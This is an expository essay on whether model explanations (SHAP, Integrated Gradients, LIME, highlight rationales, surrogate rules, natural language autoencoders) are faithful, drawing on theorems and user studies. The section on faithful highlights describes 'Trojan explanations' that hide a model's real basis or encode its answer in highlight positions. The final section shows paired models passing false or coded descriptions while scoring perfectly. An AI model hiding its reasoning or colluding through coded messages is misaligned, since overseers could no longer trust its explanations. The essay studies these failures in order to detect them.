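The methods in this family compare the input x with a baseline, which can be a single reference input or a whole distribution of inputs. SHAP uses the training data. Integrated Gradients usually uses one reference input, such as an all-black image, and adds up how the output responds to each feature along the straight line from there to x. Both methods satisfy two conditions:

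- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would have got from its own function alone.

If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does between 0 and 1 or above 1. Yet people often cite properties like completeness as reasons to rely on attribution methods.

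Let model A be f(x) = x. Let model B rise in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 2), fall in a straight line to (1, 1) and keep falling at the same rate. Both models have f(1) − f(0) = 1, so both receive an attribution of 1. If the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of model A rises to 1.1, while the output of model B drops to 0.8. If the input is an applicant's savings and the output is her credit score, she should save more under model A and less under model B to raise her score, but the explanation is the same for both.

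The reverse can also happen. Model C falls from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then rises through (1, 1). It matches model A for every input from 0.5 up, so the same advice applies to both at 1. But C's attribution is 0, which many people would read as "this feature doesn't matter".

In all three cases the attribution correctly gives the net change between 0 and 1. But a person deciding which way to move from 1 needs to know how the model's output changes near 1, and the net change does not determine that.

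### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this example into a general result by treating the reader as someone running a statistical test. She has two hypotheses about how the output changes when one feature varies within a small range around x. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. She sees only the attributions for x and uses them to reject the null hypothesis with some probability h, which is 0 or 1 unless she decides partly by chance.

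Two numbers measure how well she does. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the null hypothesis, taken for whichever model satisfying it is worst for her. Her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly rejects it, taken for the worst model that satisfies the alternative. A reader who always got it right would score 1 on both. One who ignored the attributions and always rejected with probability h would score 1 − h and h, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its results,

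specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for reading these attributions is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof depends on pairs like A and B. For any two kinds of behaviour near x, there are two models that behave in those ways and receive the same attributions. Near x, each model behaves as its hypothesis requires. Further away, its output can be raised or lowered until its average over the baseline produces the desired attribution. The reader sees the same attributions in both cases, so she rejects with the same probability h. She is right about the first model with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h, so her worst-case probabilities of being right about each kind of behaviour can't be higher than these. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since when a model depends on only one feature, that feature must receive the attribution it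 would get alone.

The theorem requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around x, and that the baseline includes something outside the range the reader asks about. A single training example outside that range is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include the bent ones, as neural networks of moderate size are. The loan model has only yes-or-no inputs, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it, and the applicant's misreadings are a separate example of the same confusion.

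### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether pairs like A and B are common. Bilodeau and colleagues first tried a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 did not match the model's actual direction there in a quarter to a half of cases.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether attributions could reveal which direction raised the output and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to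 random guessing in almost every experiment.

Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and few people care about the effect of changing one pixel, so the results on tabular data matter more for a bank.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which is the slope of the model at x (1 for model A and −2 for model B) and so always gives the right answer for small enough changes. For larger changes, the gradient can mislead. A reader who knows more about the model can also draw safe conclusions that the attributions alone don't support. For instance, if the bank guarantees that its credit score never falls when savings rise, the model can't be B.

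Finally, the theorem covers only questions about what the model does when a feature changes near x. Shapley values do divide the gap between this prediction and the average one into shares that add up to it. Bilodeau and colleagues object to using the shares for anything else. They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Those criteria may well have had no effect, but model C shows why this doesn't follow from the values.

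### What data scientists make of the plots

Experiments are needed to show whether people make the inferences that mathematics shows to be invalid. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, compared two tools in a study of people who build models professionally. One tool produced SHAP plots for a complex model built from many decision trees. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature, so a reader can see a feature's whole effect in its curve. The curves are the model, so they are necessarily faithful to it.

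Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 people at a large technology company each use one of the two tools to examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38, and the plots showed the jump correctly.

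Only four of the 11 recognized a problem. One participant with the additive model said that age 38 seemed to have the greatest positive influence on income, adding, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The curve showed how the model's prediction varies with age, but this participant took it as a finding about people's incomes. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the study's six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

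Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists, giving them all access to a tutorial and later asking what the axes of the plots represented. Every plot had one axis for a score, such as the SHAP value. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent described the score accurately, another 16.4 percent were partly right, and 54.6 percent did not understand it at all. For each of the other two kinds of plot, only 1.9 percent described it accurately. People who got it wrong often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's true income group. Yet about two thirds leaned towards deploying the model.

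These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. A person can know that a longer bar means more influence without being able to define the units, and many people write as little as possible in a survey. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they struggled to distinguish a rough understanding from a deeper one. Half the participants also saw plots with the feature names deliberately mixed up, although this doesn't change what an axis represents.

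People who used the additive model answered multiple-choice questions about the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP, and they found the work less demanding. Kaur and colleagues didn't isolate the reason. One plausible explanation is that an additive curve shows directly how the prediction changes with a feature, which is what most people expect a plot to show.

### Long words and red full stops

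Misreading can begin even earlier, in how a person perceives the explanation on the screen. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 sentences from online reviews to each of 50 people recruited on the internet. Shades of red behind the words supposedly marked how important each one was to a model that judged whether reviews were positive. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. Schuff and colleagues actually used no model and chose the shades at random, to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

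The colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, as it should. But the ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise occurred because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences received lower ratings than words of the same colour in short ones, and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings.

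They repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who thought the model was checking facts, and then with 60 people who saw real scores from Integrated Gradients. Apart from the colour itself, word length was the only factor that affected ratings in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again with passages from Wikipedia, both for random scores and for SHAP values.

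The participants' comments show a second source of error. One participant saw a full stop marked in red, rated it 3 and explained that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. This person understood the colour but relied instead on a sensible view of how to judge a review. But if a model has learned to rely on punctuation, an engineer needs the explanation to show this because nobody would expect it. A reader who reinterprets the explanation to fit her expectations will miss the fault.

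When Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars beside the text instead of colours behind it, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other effects remained. They also tried adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors. This stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

These studies measured ratings, not decisions, so they can't show how much harm the errors do. There is also no correct rating from 1 to 7 for a given shade of red. But the studies do show that a reader can come away thinking two words with the same score differ in importance.

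### Highlights that are faithful by construction

Some systems guarantee faithfulness by working in two stages. A selector reads the whole text and highlights a few words, and a predictor then produces the answer from those words alone. Researchers have called such highlights faithful because the predictor provably receives no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that this guarantee is much weaker than it sounds.

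In one hypothetical example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it decides on a negative answer. But it highlights "disappointed", which looks like a proper reason, and the predictor returns "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the answer would have been positive. Someone reading the highlight would never suspect that "Iran" had determined the answer, and would think the model had put too much weight on an ordinary word.

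The same trick works with loans. Suppose the bank splits its model into two programs. The first reads all three inputs and works out the correct decision. It then forwards one fact in the applicant's favour if the decision is to approve, or one fact against her if it is to refuse. The second program approves anyone whose forwarded fact is favourable. Together, the programs make the same eight decisions as the original model. The bank can now truthfully tell our applicant that the program that approved her read only her clean record. She will naturally conclude that her income made no difference, but without it the first program would have forwarded the missing guarantor and the second would have refused her.

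A selector can also pass on the answer without using the meaning of the words, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess a system's answers from the positions of the highlights alone. For FRESH, one of three systems they examined, the classifier beat chance on all six data sets, by about 2 to 10 percentage points. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. The positions may match the answers for another reason, such as writers putting their complaints at the end, but nothing in the two-stage design prevents the selector from using position to pass on the answer.

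Jacovi and Goldberg think people misread a highlight because they read intentions into it. A reader may take it as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything relevant, or as evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. The two-stage system guarantees neither, because the selector may already have made a hidden decision. Jacovi and Goldberg did not test which of these readers assume. They rely on social science research, including a 1944 experiment in which people attributed emotions and aims to moving geometric shapes.

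Jacovi and Goldberg change the order of the steps rather than try to make the highlights more convincing, which would not help because "disappointed" is already convincing. The predictor first answers from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same answer on their own, and the system checks that they do. This procedure ensures that the highlight is evidence for the answer. But like the sufficiency measure, the check covers only one case, so the highlight is still weaker than a sufficient reason.

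### Whether training is the remedy

Statisticians have faced this problem for much longer. Many scientists take a p-value of 0.05 to mean there is a 5 percent chance that the effect doesn't exist. To see how wrong this can be, suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If their experiments detect 80 percent of real effects, they will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, which is 5 percent of the other 900. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36 percent, concern effects that don't exist.

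The p-value is correct in all of these tests, but it isn't enough to answer the scientist's question, because the answer also depends on how many of the ideas were right to begin with. Similarly, an attribution of 1 isn't enough to determine the direction of the model at x, which depends on a shape that the number doesn't capture. There are other parallels. Bordt and colleagues list the mistaken belief that failing to reject the null hypothesis shows that it is true, which closely resembles the belief that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant.

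Statistics are still worth using even though people misread them, and Bordt and colleagues think explanations such as SHAP likewise need trained readers. The survey by Kaur and colleagues partly supports this view. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, and those with longer experience were less willing to deploy the model.

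The same survey gives reasons for doubt. All the participants had some experience of machine learning and access to a tutorial, but very few could say what the scores meant. Familiarity with the particular tool did not significantly predict accuracy once the researchers controlled for general experience. Experienced participants may also have differed from the others in ways that a course would not reproduce. Longer training may not be enough either, since scientists with years of statistical training still misinterpret p-values, which are simpler than Shapley values and have an agreed meaning.

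Training also can't supply information that the explanation lacks. The impossibility theorem applies to every rule for reading the attributions, including an expert's best rule. A well-trained reader who sees an attribution of 1 will know that it doesn't show whether raising the input would help, and will run the model on a higher input to find out. This is much better than drawing a false conclusion, and may be reason enough to train her, but it doesn't make the attribution any more useful for her question.

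Training therefore makes most sense for people who often use the same kind of explanation and have a question it can answer, such as a bank's analysts who need to divide a prediction into shares. An applicant may read only one such explanation in ten years, so a bank that sends her Shapley values has to expect her to read them as advice.

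## Is there a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity?

If applicants misread Shapley values, the bank could send them a simpler explanation, but it may not be true of the model. Weld and Bansal think a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, but that these aims "almost always conflict". They give the example of a neural network with millions of nodes. A complete record of how it reached one prediction would be far too complex for a person to understand, and any simplification would sacrifice faithfulness.

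Contrary to this argument, an explanation can omit something without becoming less faithful. The sufficient reason {I = 1, D = 1}, for example, leaves out guarantors and is still true. A short explanation of a complex model has to omit something, but whether it also has to distort the model depends on how much it is meant to cover.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the bank wants one rule that describes its whole model but mentions only one or two of the three inputs. No such rule matches the model on all eight possible applicants, but "approve if there is a guarantor" matches it on seven. The exception is the applicant we have been following, who has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. Anyone who relied on the rule would think the bank had refused her.

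The rule "approve if there is a high income or a guarantor" also matches the model on seven applicants, including our applicant. But it approves a person with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor, whom the model refuses. Our applicant would be in that position if she fell behind on her repayments, and the rule wrongly implies that she would still get the loan.

Both rules have a fidelity of 7/8 because fidelity is an average, which doesn't reflect whom the mistakes affect. Rudin (2018) objects to surrogate models for this reason in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a person who can't tell whether her own explanation is correct has no reason to trust it. The bank could at least compare the surrogate's output with the model's for each applicant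 before sending an explanation. This check would reject the guarantor rule for our applicant, but it would pass the other rule, because that rule's mistake concerns a change she hasn't made yet.

Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

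Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. This is a good argument about surrogate models, which are what Rudin means by "explanations". It doesn't apply to a statement such as "your income and record were sufficient", because nobody could use that statement in place of the model.

### The LIME objective

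LIME, the tool that imitates a model near one input, reduces the problem by making the surrogate answer for a smaller region. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and G is a family of simple models, such as short weighted sums. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The term L is a penalty for disagreeing with the model, and πₓ makes disagreements near x count for more:

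L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over altered versions z of the input. D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Strictly, g receives a simplified version of z, such as a list of the words it contains. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones, so the designer sets the maximum length and LIME searches for the most faithful explanation within it.

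We can apply the objective to the loan applicant, using rules instead of weighted sums. D is the number of inputs in which two applicants differ, and we choose σ so that the weights are 1 for the applicant herself, 1/2 for people who differ from her in one input, 1/16 for two and 1/512 for three.

| Rule | Agreement with the model | Correct about her | Weighted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 7 of 8 | No | 1 |
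| High income or guarantor | 7 of 8 | Yes | 0.5 |
| High income and clean record | 5 of 8 | Yes | 0.13 |
| The full model | 8 of 8 | Yes | 0 |

If an explanation can use only two inputs, the best choice is the loan officer's rule, "high income and clean record", even though it has the worst overall agreement in the table. The rule is right about the applicant and everyone who differs from her in a single input. Its only mistakes are about people who have guarantors and differ from her in more than one input. A short explanation can therefore be exactly true within a small enough region. But the rule doesn't specify where that region ends, and the officer mistakenly applied it to everybody.

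Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave so irregularly, even close to x, that no short weighted sum is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how much the sum and the model disagree on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. The features used in an explanation can also be too limited to express the true reason for a prediction. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", the true explanation is simply "sepia", but LIME describes images by which patches are present, and no list of patches can express that.

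An approximate explanation can expose a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of new examples. LIME's short lists of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. An engineer can see from these words that the classifier will fail elsewhere, even without knowing their exact weights.

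### A list of every input

The opposite extreme is to give the complete input as the explanation. This can't be wrong, because the complete input is always a sufficient reason for the model's output. The bank could tell every applicant that its decision followed from her income, her record and whether she had a guarantor, and this would be true whatever model it used.

Chaudhary, Renda and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *COMET*, which explains models that predict how long a processor takes to run a short block of code. The set of all the block's features is trivially faithful, but it would explain any model's prediction equally well, so we learn nothing from it about a particular model.

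We can measure how little the complete list of her inputs tells us by counting the models it rules out. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible models with three yes-or-no inputs, because each of the eight possible applicants can be approved or rejected, and 128 of them approve our applicant. The complete list is a sufficient reason under all 128, so it rules out none of them. The shorter reason {I = 1, D = 1} implies that she would also be approved with a guarantor, which leaves 64 models. If her high income alone were sufficient, only 16 would remain. Shorter sufficient reasons are therefore more informative, whereas a surrogate loses information when a designer shortens it.

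A short sufficient reason may not exist. Suppose a model has 30 inputs and approves whenever an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one input reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the full list of 30.

A designer can shorten the list by accepting some exceptions. Chaudhary and colleagues accept a set of features if the prediction stays about the same, with a probability above some threshold, when the other features vary. Among the sets that pass, they choose the one that applies to the most blocks of code. In one case, a model predicted 1.3 processor cycles for three instructions, and the explanation was that the second instruction needed the result of the first. On the loan model, a threshold of 75 percent would allow the explanation "high income", since the model approves three of the four applicants who have one. This explanation is half as long as the exact one but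 wrong about a quarter of the people it covers. Accepting exceptions doesn't help with the 30-input model, because someone who knows 29 of the inputs still has no better than an even chance of guessing the output.

### Optimizing for both aims at once

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, put both aims into one objective. Their method, MUSE, describes a model with rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules describe what the model predicts within that group. MUSE looks for the set of rules R that maximizes

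λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

The first two terms reward simplicity, meaning few conditions and little overlap between the features in the outer and inner rules. The next two reward clarity, meaning few cases covered by more than one rule and few left uncovered. The last rewards agreement with the model. The weights λ set the relative importance of each term, and fixed limits apply to the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best R is computationally hard, so MUSE uses a search that guarantees a score of at least about one fifth of the maximum.

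Lakkaraju and colleagues used MUSE to explain a neural network that diagnosed depression. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, MUSE's explanations agreed with the network on about 80 percent of cases, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to agree as often. Better optimization can therefore make an explanation more faithful without making it longer, so some explanations are both longer and less faithful than they need to be.

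They also asked 33 people what the model would predict for particular patients, giving each person an explanation from one of three methods. People with MUSE's rules got 94.5 percent right, compared with 89.2 and 83.7 percent for the other two methods, and answered faster. With five questions per person and equal groups, each method would have had 55 answers, so each method would have been about three correct answers ahead of the next. Another 11 people, whose explanations were organized around the features in the question, got 98.3 percent right in about half the time.

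Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the explanation, not the network, so these scores measure how well people read the rules. If an explanation agrees with the network on 80 percent of cases, someone who reads it perfectly will still be wrong about the network in one case out of five. The study shows that MUSE's rules are readable, and a separate measurement shows how faithful they are, but nobody tested whether readers could predict the network's output.

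Joint optimization also requires someone to choose the weights. Suppose the bank scores a rule by adding the number of applicants it gets wrong to λ times the number of inputs it mentions, and picks the rule with the lowest total. The full model scores 3λ, the guarantor rule scores 1 + λ, "high income or guarantor" scores 1 + 2λ, and "approve everyone" scores 3. For any λ between 1/2 and 2, the guarantor rule has the lowest total, although it is wrong about our applicant, because the score counts errors across all applicants and gives ours no extra weight.

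### Asking only as many questions as necessary

Information pursuit limits the explanation to questions that people can understand and requires the prediction to follow from the answers. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) applies it to photographs. The system has a fixed set of questions, such as whether the picture contains wings. It selects each question based on the answers so far, records the answer, and stops when its confidence is high enough to name the object. The list of questions and answers is the explanation.

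The ideal strategy solves this problem:

minimize the average number of questions, subject to average KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | answers) ) ≤ ε

X is the picture and Y is its label. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The condition therefore requires the answers to be almost as informative about the label as the whole picture. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so information pursuit always selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most.

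On the loan model, with all eight applicants equally common, asking about the guarantor removes 0.55 bits of uncertainty on average, while asking about either income or the record removes only 0.05. The system therefore asks about the guarantor first. If the answer is yes, the decision is settled. If it is no, the system asks about income, and it asks about the record only if the income is high. It asks 1.75 questions per applicant on average. Our applicant needs all three, so her explanation accurately records how the system reached its decision, but it includes the missing guarantor, which was unnecessary and which her smallest sufficient reason leaves out.

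The method avoids one of the tricks described earlier, in which a selector reads the whole input, makes the decision and then passes on a harmless-looking word. The part that chooses the questions receives only the earlier answers. Those answers come from CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a phrase matches a picture. Kolek and colleagues turn each score into a yes or no, because an exact score could carry information beyond whether the thing is present. Using yes-or-no answers lowers accuracy somewhat.

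CLIP remains a black box, and it makes mistakes. For a picture of a jellyfish, CLIP's answers were that the picture contained "spaghetti-like strands", that the subject swam and that it resembled a UFO. Another answer was wrong: that the picture contained an anemone. The system still labeled the picture correctly, and the list of answers faithfully recorded what it had used to do so, but the list would mislead a reader who took it as a description of the picture.

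The explanations also get long when the task is hard. With 10 questions, the system correctly classified 95.1 percent of pictures in a data set with 10 kinds of object. On a data set with 200 species of bird, it reached only 74.5 percent, even with 100 questions, and few people will read 100 answers. Across the data sets, the system was less accurate than an unrestricted network that used the same image features. Because information pursuit secures faithfulness by building a new classifier, the trade-off is between simplicity and accuracy.

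### What an exact short answer costs to compute

A short and exactly true answer may exist but take too long to find. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find smallest changes and smallest sufficient reasons for three kinds of model. These include decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, and linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

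| Task | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution fast, but no known method always finds one fast, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, the hard part is confirming that no counterexample exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and would remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

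Linear classifiers are easy to handle because sorting the inputs by their contribution finds both the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason. The loan model, program B, is a linear classifier. It gives one point each for income and record and two for a guarantor, and approves at two points. Our applicant has exactly two. To find the smallest change, we remove her largest contributions first, and losing one point is enough to reverse the decision. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep her largest contributions and assume the worst about everything else. Income alone guarantees only one point, but income and record together guarantee the two she needs.

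No such ordering works for neural networks in general, since the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Confirming that some set of inputs is a sufficient reason may require trying every combination of values for the rest, which is about a trillion combinations if 40 yes-or-no inputs are left over. A smallest change is easier to confirm, because one example where the change alters the output proves that a change of that size works.

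Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which are often considered easy to understand. A designer can settle for an irreducible sufficient reason instead, found by starting with the whole input and dropping features as long as the rest remain sufficient. This is fast for a decision tree, but the result depends on the order in which features are dropped. For an applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, dropping the guarantor first leads to {I = 1, D = 1}, while dropping the income first leads to the shorter {G = 1}.

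Restricting the query to realistic inputs can make the answer shorter, as it did when nobody with a high income had a bad record. It can also make the answer much harder to find. Amir and colleagues show that if a neural network judges which inputs are realistic, the query becomes as hard as it would be for explaining a neural network, however simple the model being explained is. Finding the smallest change for a decision tree is fast without the restriction but becomes NP-complete with it, and finding the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier goes from fast to Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

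Amir and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, finding the smallest change also becomes NP-complete once a judge of realism is added, even a linear one. The change must be large enough to reverse the decision but small enough to stay realistic, so the designer may have to find inputs whose contributions add up to an exact amount. This is like paying a bill exactly with the coins in your pocket, and taking the largest first no longer works. They also acknowledge that a judge of realism is hard to build and will usually be only approximate, so an answer that is exact relative to the judge may still overlook a realistic applicant.

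These results all describe the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that problems that are hard in theory are often manageable in practice, because modern logic solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, researchers have computed exact explanations faster than approximate ones. But Chaudhary and colleagues judged in 2024 that exact methods did not yet scale to complex models, so they used sampling instead. When a designer samples because an exact search would take too long, the explanation loses faithfulness because computing time is limited, not because the explanation is short.

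### Building models that are simple from the start

Rudin would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes. Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to using them. She argues that for tables of data with meaningful features, such as age or income, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models.

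Her main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. The shorter model is also easier to apply correctly. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error.

A readable model can even end up more accurate, because people notice problems and correct them. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements. Weld and Bansal describe an additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. One of its curves showed asthma lowering the risk, probably because patients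 with asthma received prompt and aggressive treatment. Doctors could see the error and set that term to zero. In a neural network, the error might have stayed hidden and made untreated patients with asthma look safe.

This argument is strong when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful features, as may well be true for a bank's loan model. It is weaker for pictures, sound and text. Weld and Bansal write that, with millions of features, the readable models then available performed much worse than neural networks. In the bird species example, a gap remained for a later system designed to be readable. Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

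Readable models can also be long. The pneumonia model had 56 components, each with its own graph. A model that includes interactions may need a graph for every pair of features, and 50 features form 1,225 pairs. According to Marques-Silva, a path through a decision tree can contain any number of redundant tests. People who could read the apartment formula in full were also worse at catching its largest mistake, so a readable model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

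Madsen and colleagues also point out that many companies lack the expertise to develop a special model and have to use one off the shelf, and that researchers often make only part of a model readable. For instance, a neural modular network answers a question by producing a short program, such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each step is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

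Even where it succeeds, Rudin's proposal changes the decisions as well as the explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its model with "approve if there is a guarantor". The explanation is now short and perfectly faithful, but our applicant no longer gets her loan. If she would have repaid it, both she and the bank are worse off. If a simple model decides as well as the complex one, as in the COMPAS example, nobody is worse off, so the bank should look for such a model before it tries to explain a complicated one.

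### Asking a narrower question

The bank can also keep its model and simplify the explanation by claiming less, as it does when it tells our applicant only that her income and record were sufficient. Simplifying in this way does not sacrifice faithfulness, although that remains a risk with surrogates.

Narrowing the question can make an explanation simpler, but the explanation is useful only if it still covers what people need to know. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Each may correctly mark the part of the photograph the network relied on, but neither shows how the network used that part, so the maps don't help a reader distinguish the evidence for a dog from the evidence for a flute.

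Several narrow answers can cover more of the model than a single one. Weld and Bansal propose a dialogue in which the user keeps asking questions until she is satisfied. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a fish, and the user asks why. The explanation makes her suspect that the classifier relied on the background, so she asks which training pictures influenced it most. These contain clownfish as well as anemones, and she then removes the background and runs the classifier again. Each answer is short, and she decides how much detail she needs.

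The dialogue doesn't make a hard query faster to compute, and answers that come from a surrogate can be wrong. It also depends on the user knowing what to ask. An engineer who never thinks of the hospital tag on an X-ray can ask a model many questions and get short, true answers that don't mention it.

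## A hard case: plain-language descriptions of a model's internal state

The engineer who never thinks of the hospital tag needs an explanation that doesn't depend on her asking the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for producing such explanations, published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The method trains a language model to describe another model's activations in plain English. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a neural network's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. Even in a small language model, the list has thousands of entries, and nobody can read it directly.

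Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", so the plain-language question is what Claude is thinking. The formal question is which text would let another model rebuild the list of numbers that represents Claude's internal state. A text can answer the formal question well and still be a bad answer to what people care about, which is what Claude is thinking.

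### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h inside a fixed prompt, in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
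3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h and returns its estimate of the original numbers, AR(z).
4. The researchers measure how far AR(z) is from h and adjust both copies to reduce the distance.

The quantity they reduce is the reconstruction error, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Training doesn't require anyone to supply the correct description, which is useful because it is unknown.

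Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and 0.2 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

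### What keeps the text readable

This loss does not require the description to be true. Take program B, the points version of the loan model, and treat its stored total as the activation. Suppose the verbalizer always writes a total one point too high, and the reconstructor always subtracts one from it. The reconstruction is perfect and the FVE is 1, yet every description is false. A pair that used "xq" for a total of 2 and "zb" for a total of 3 would score just as well, but no human could understand the descriptions.

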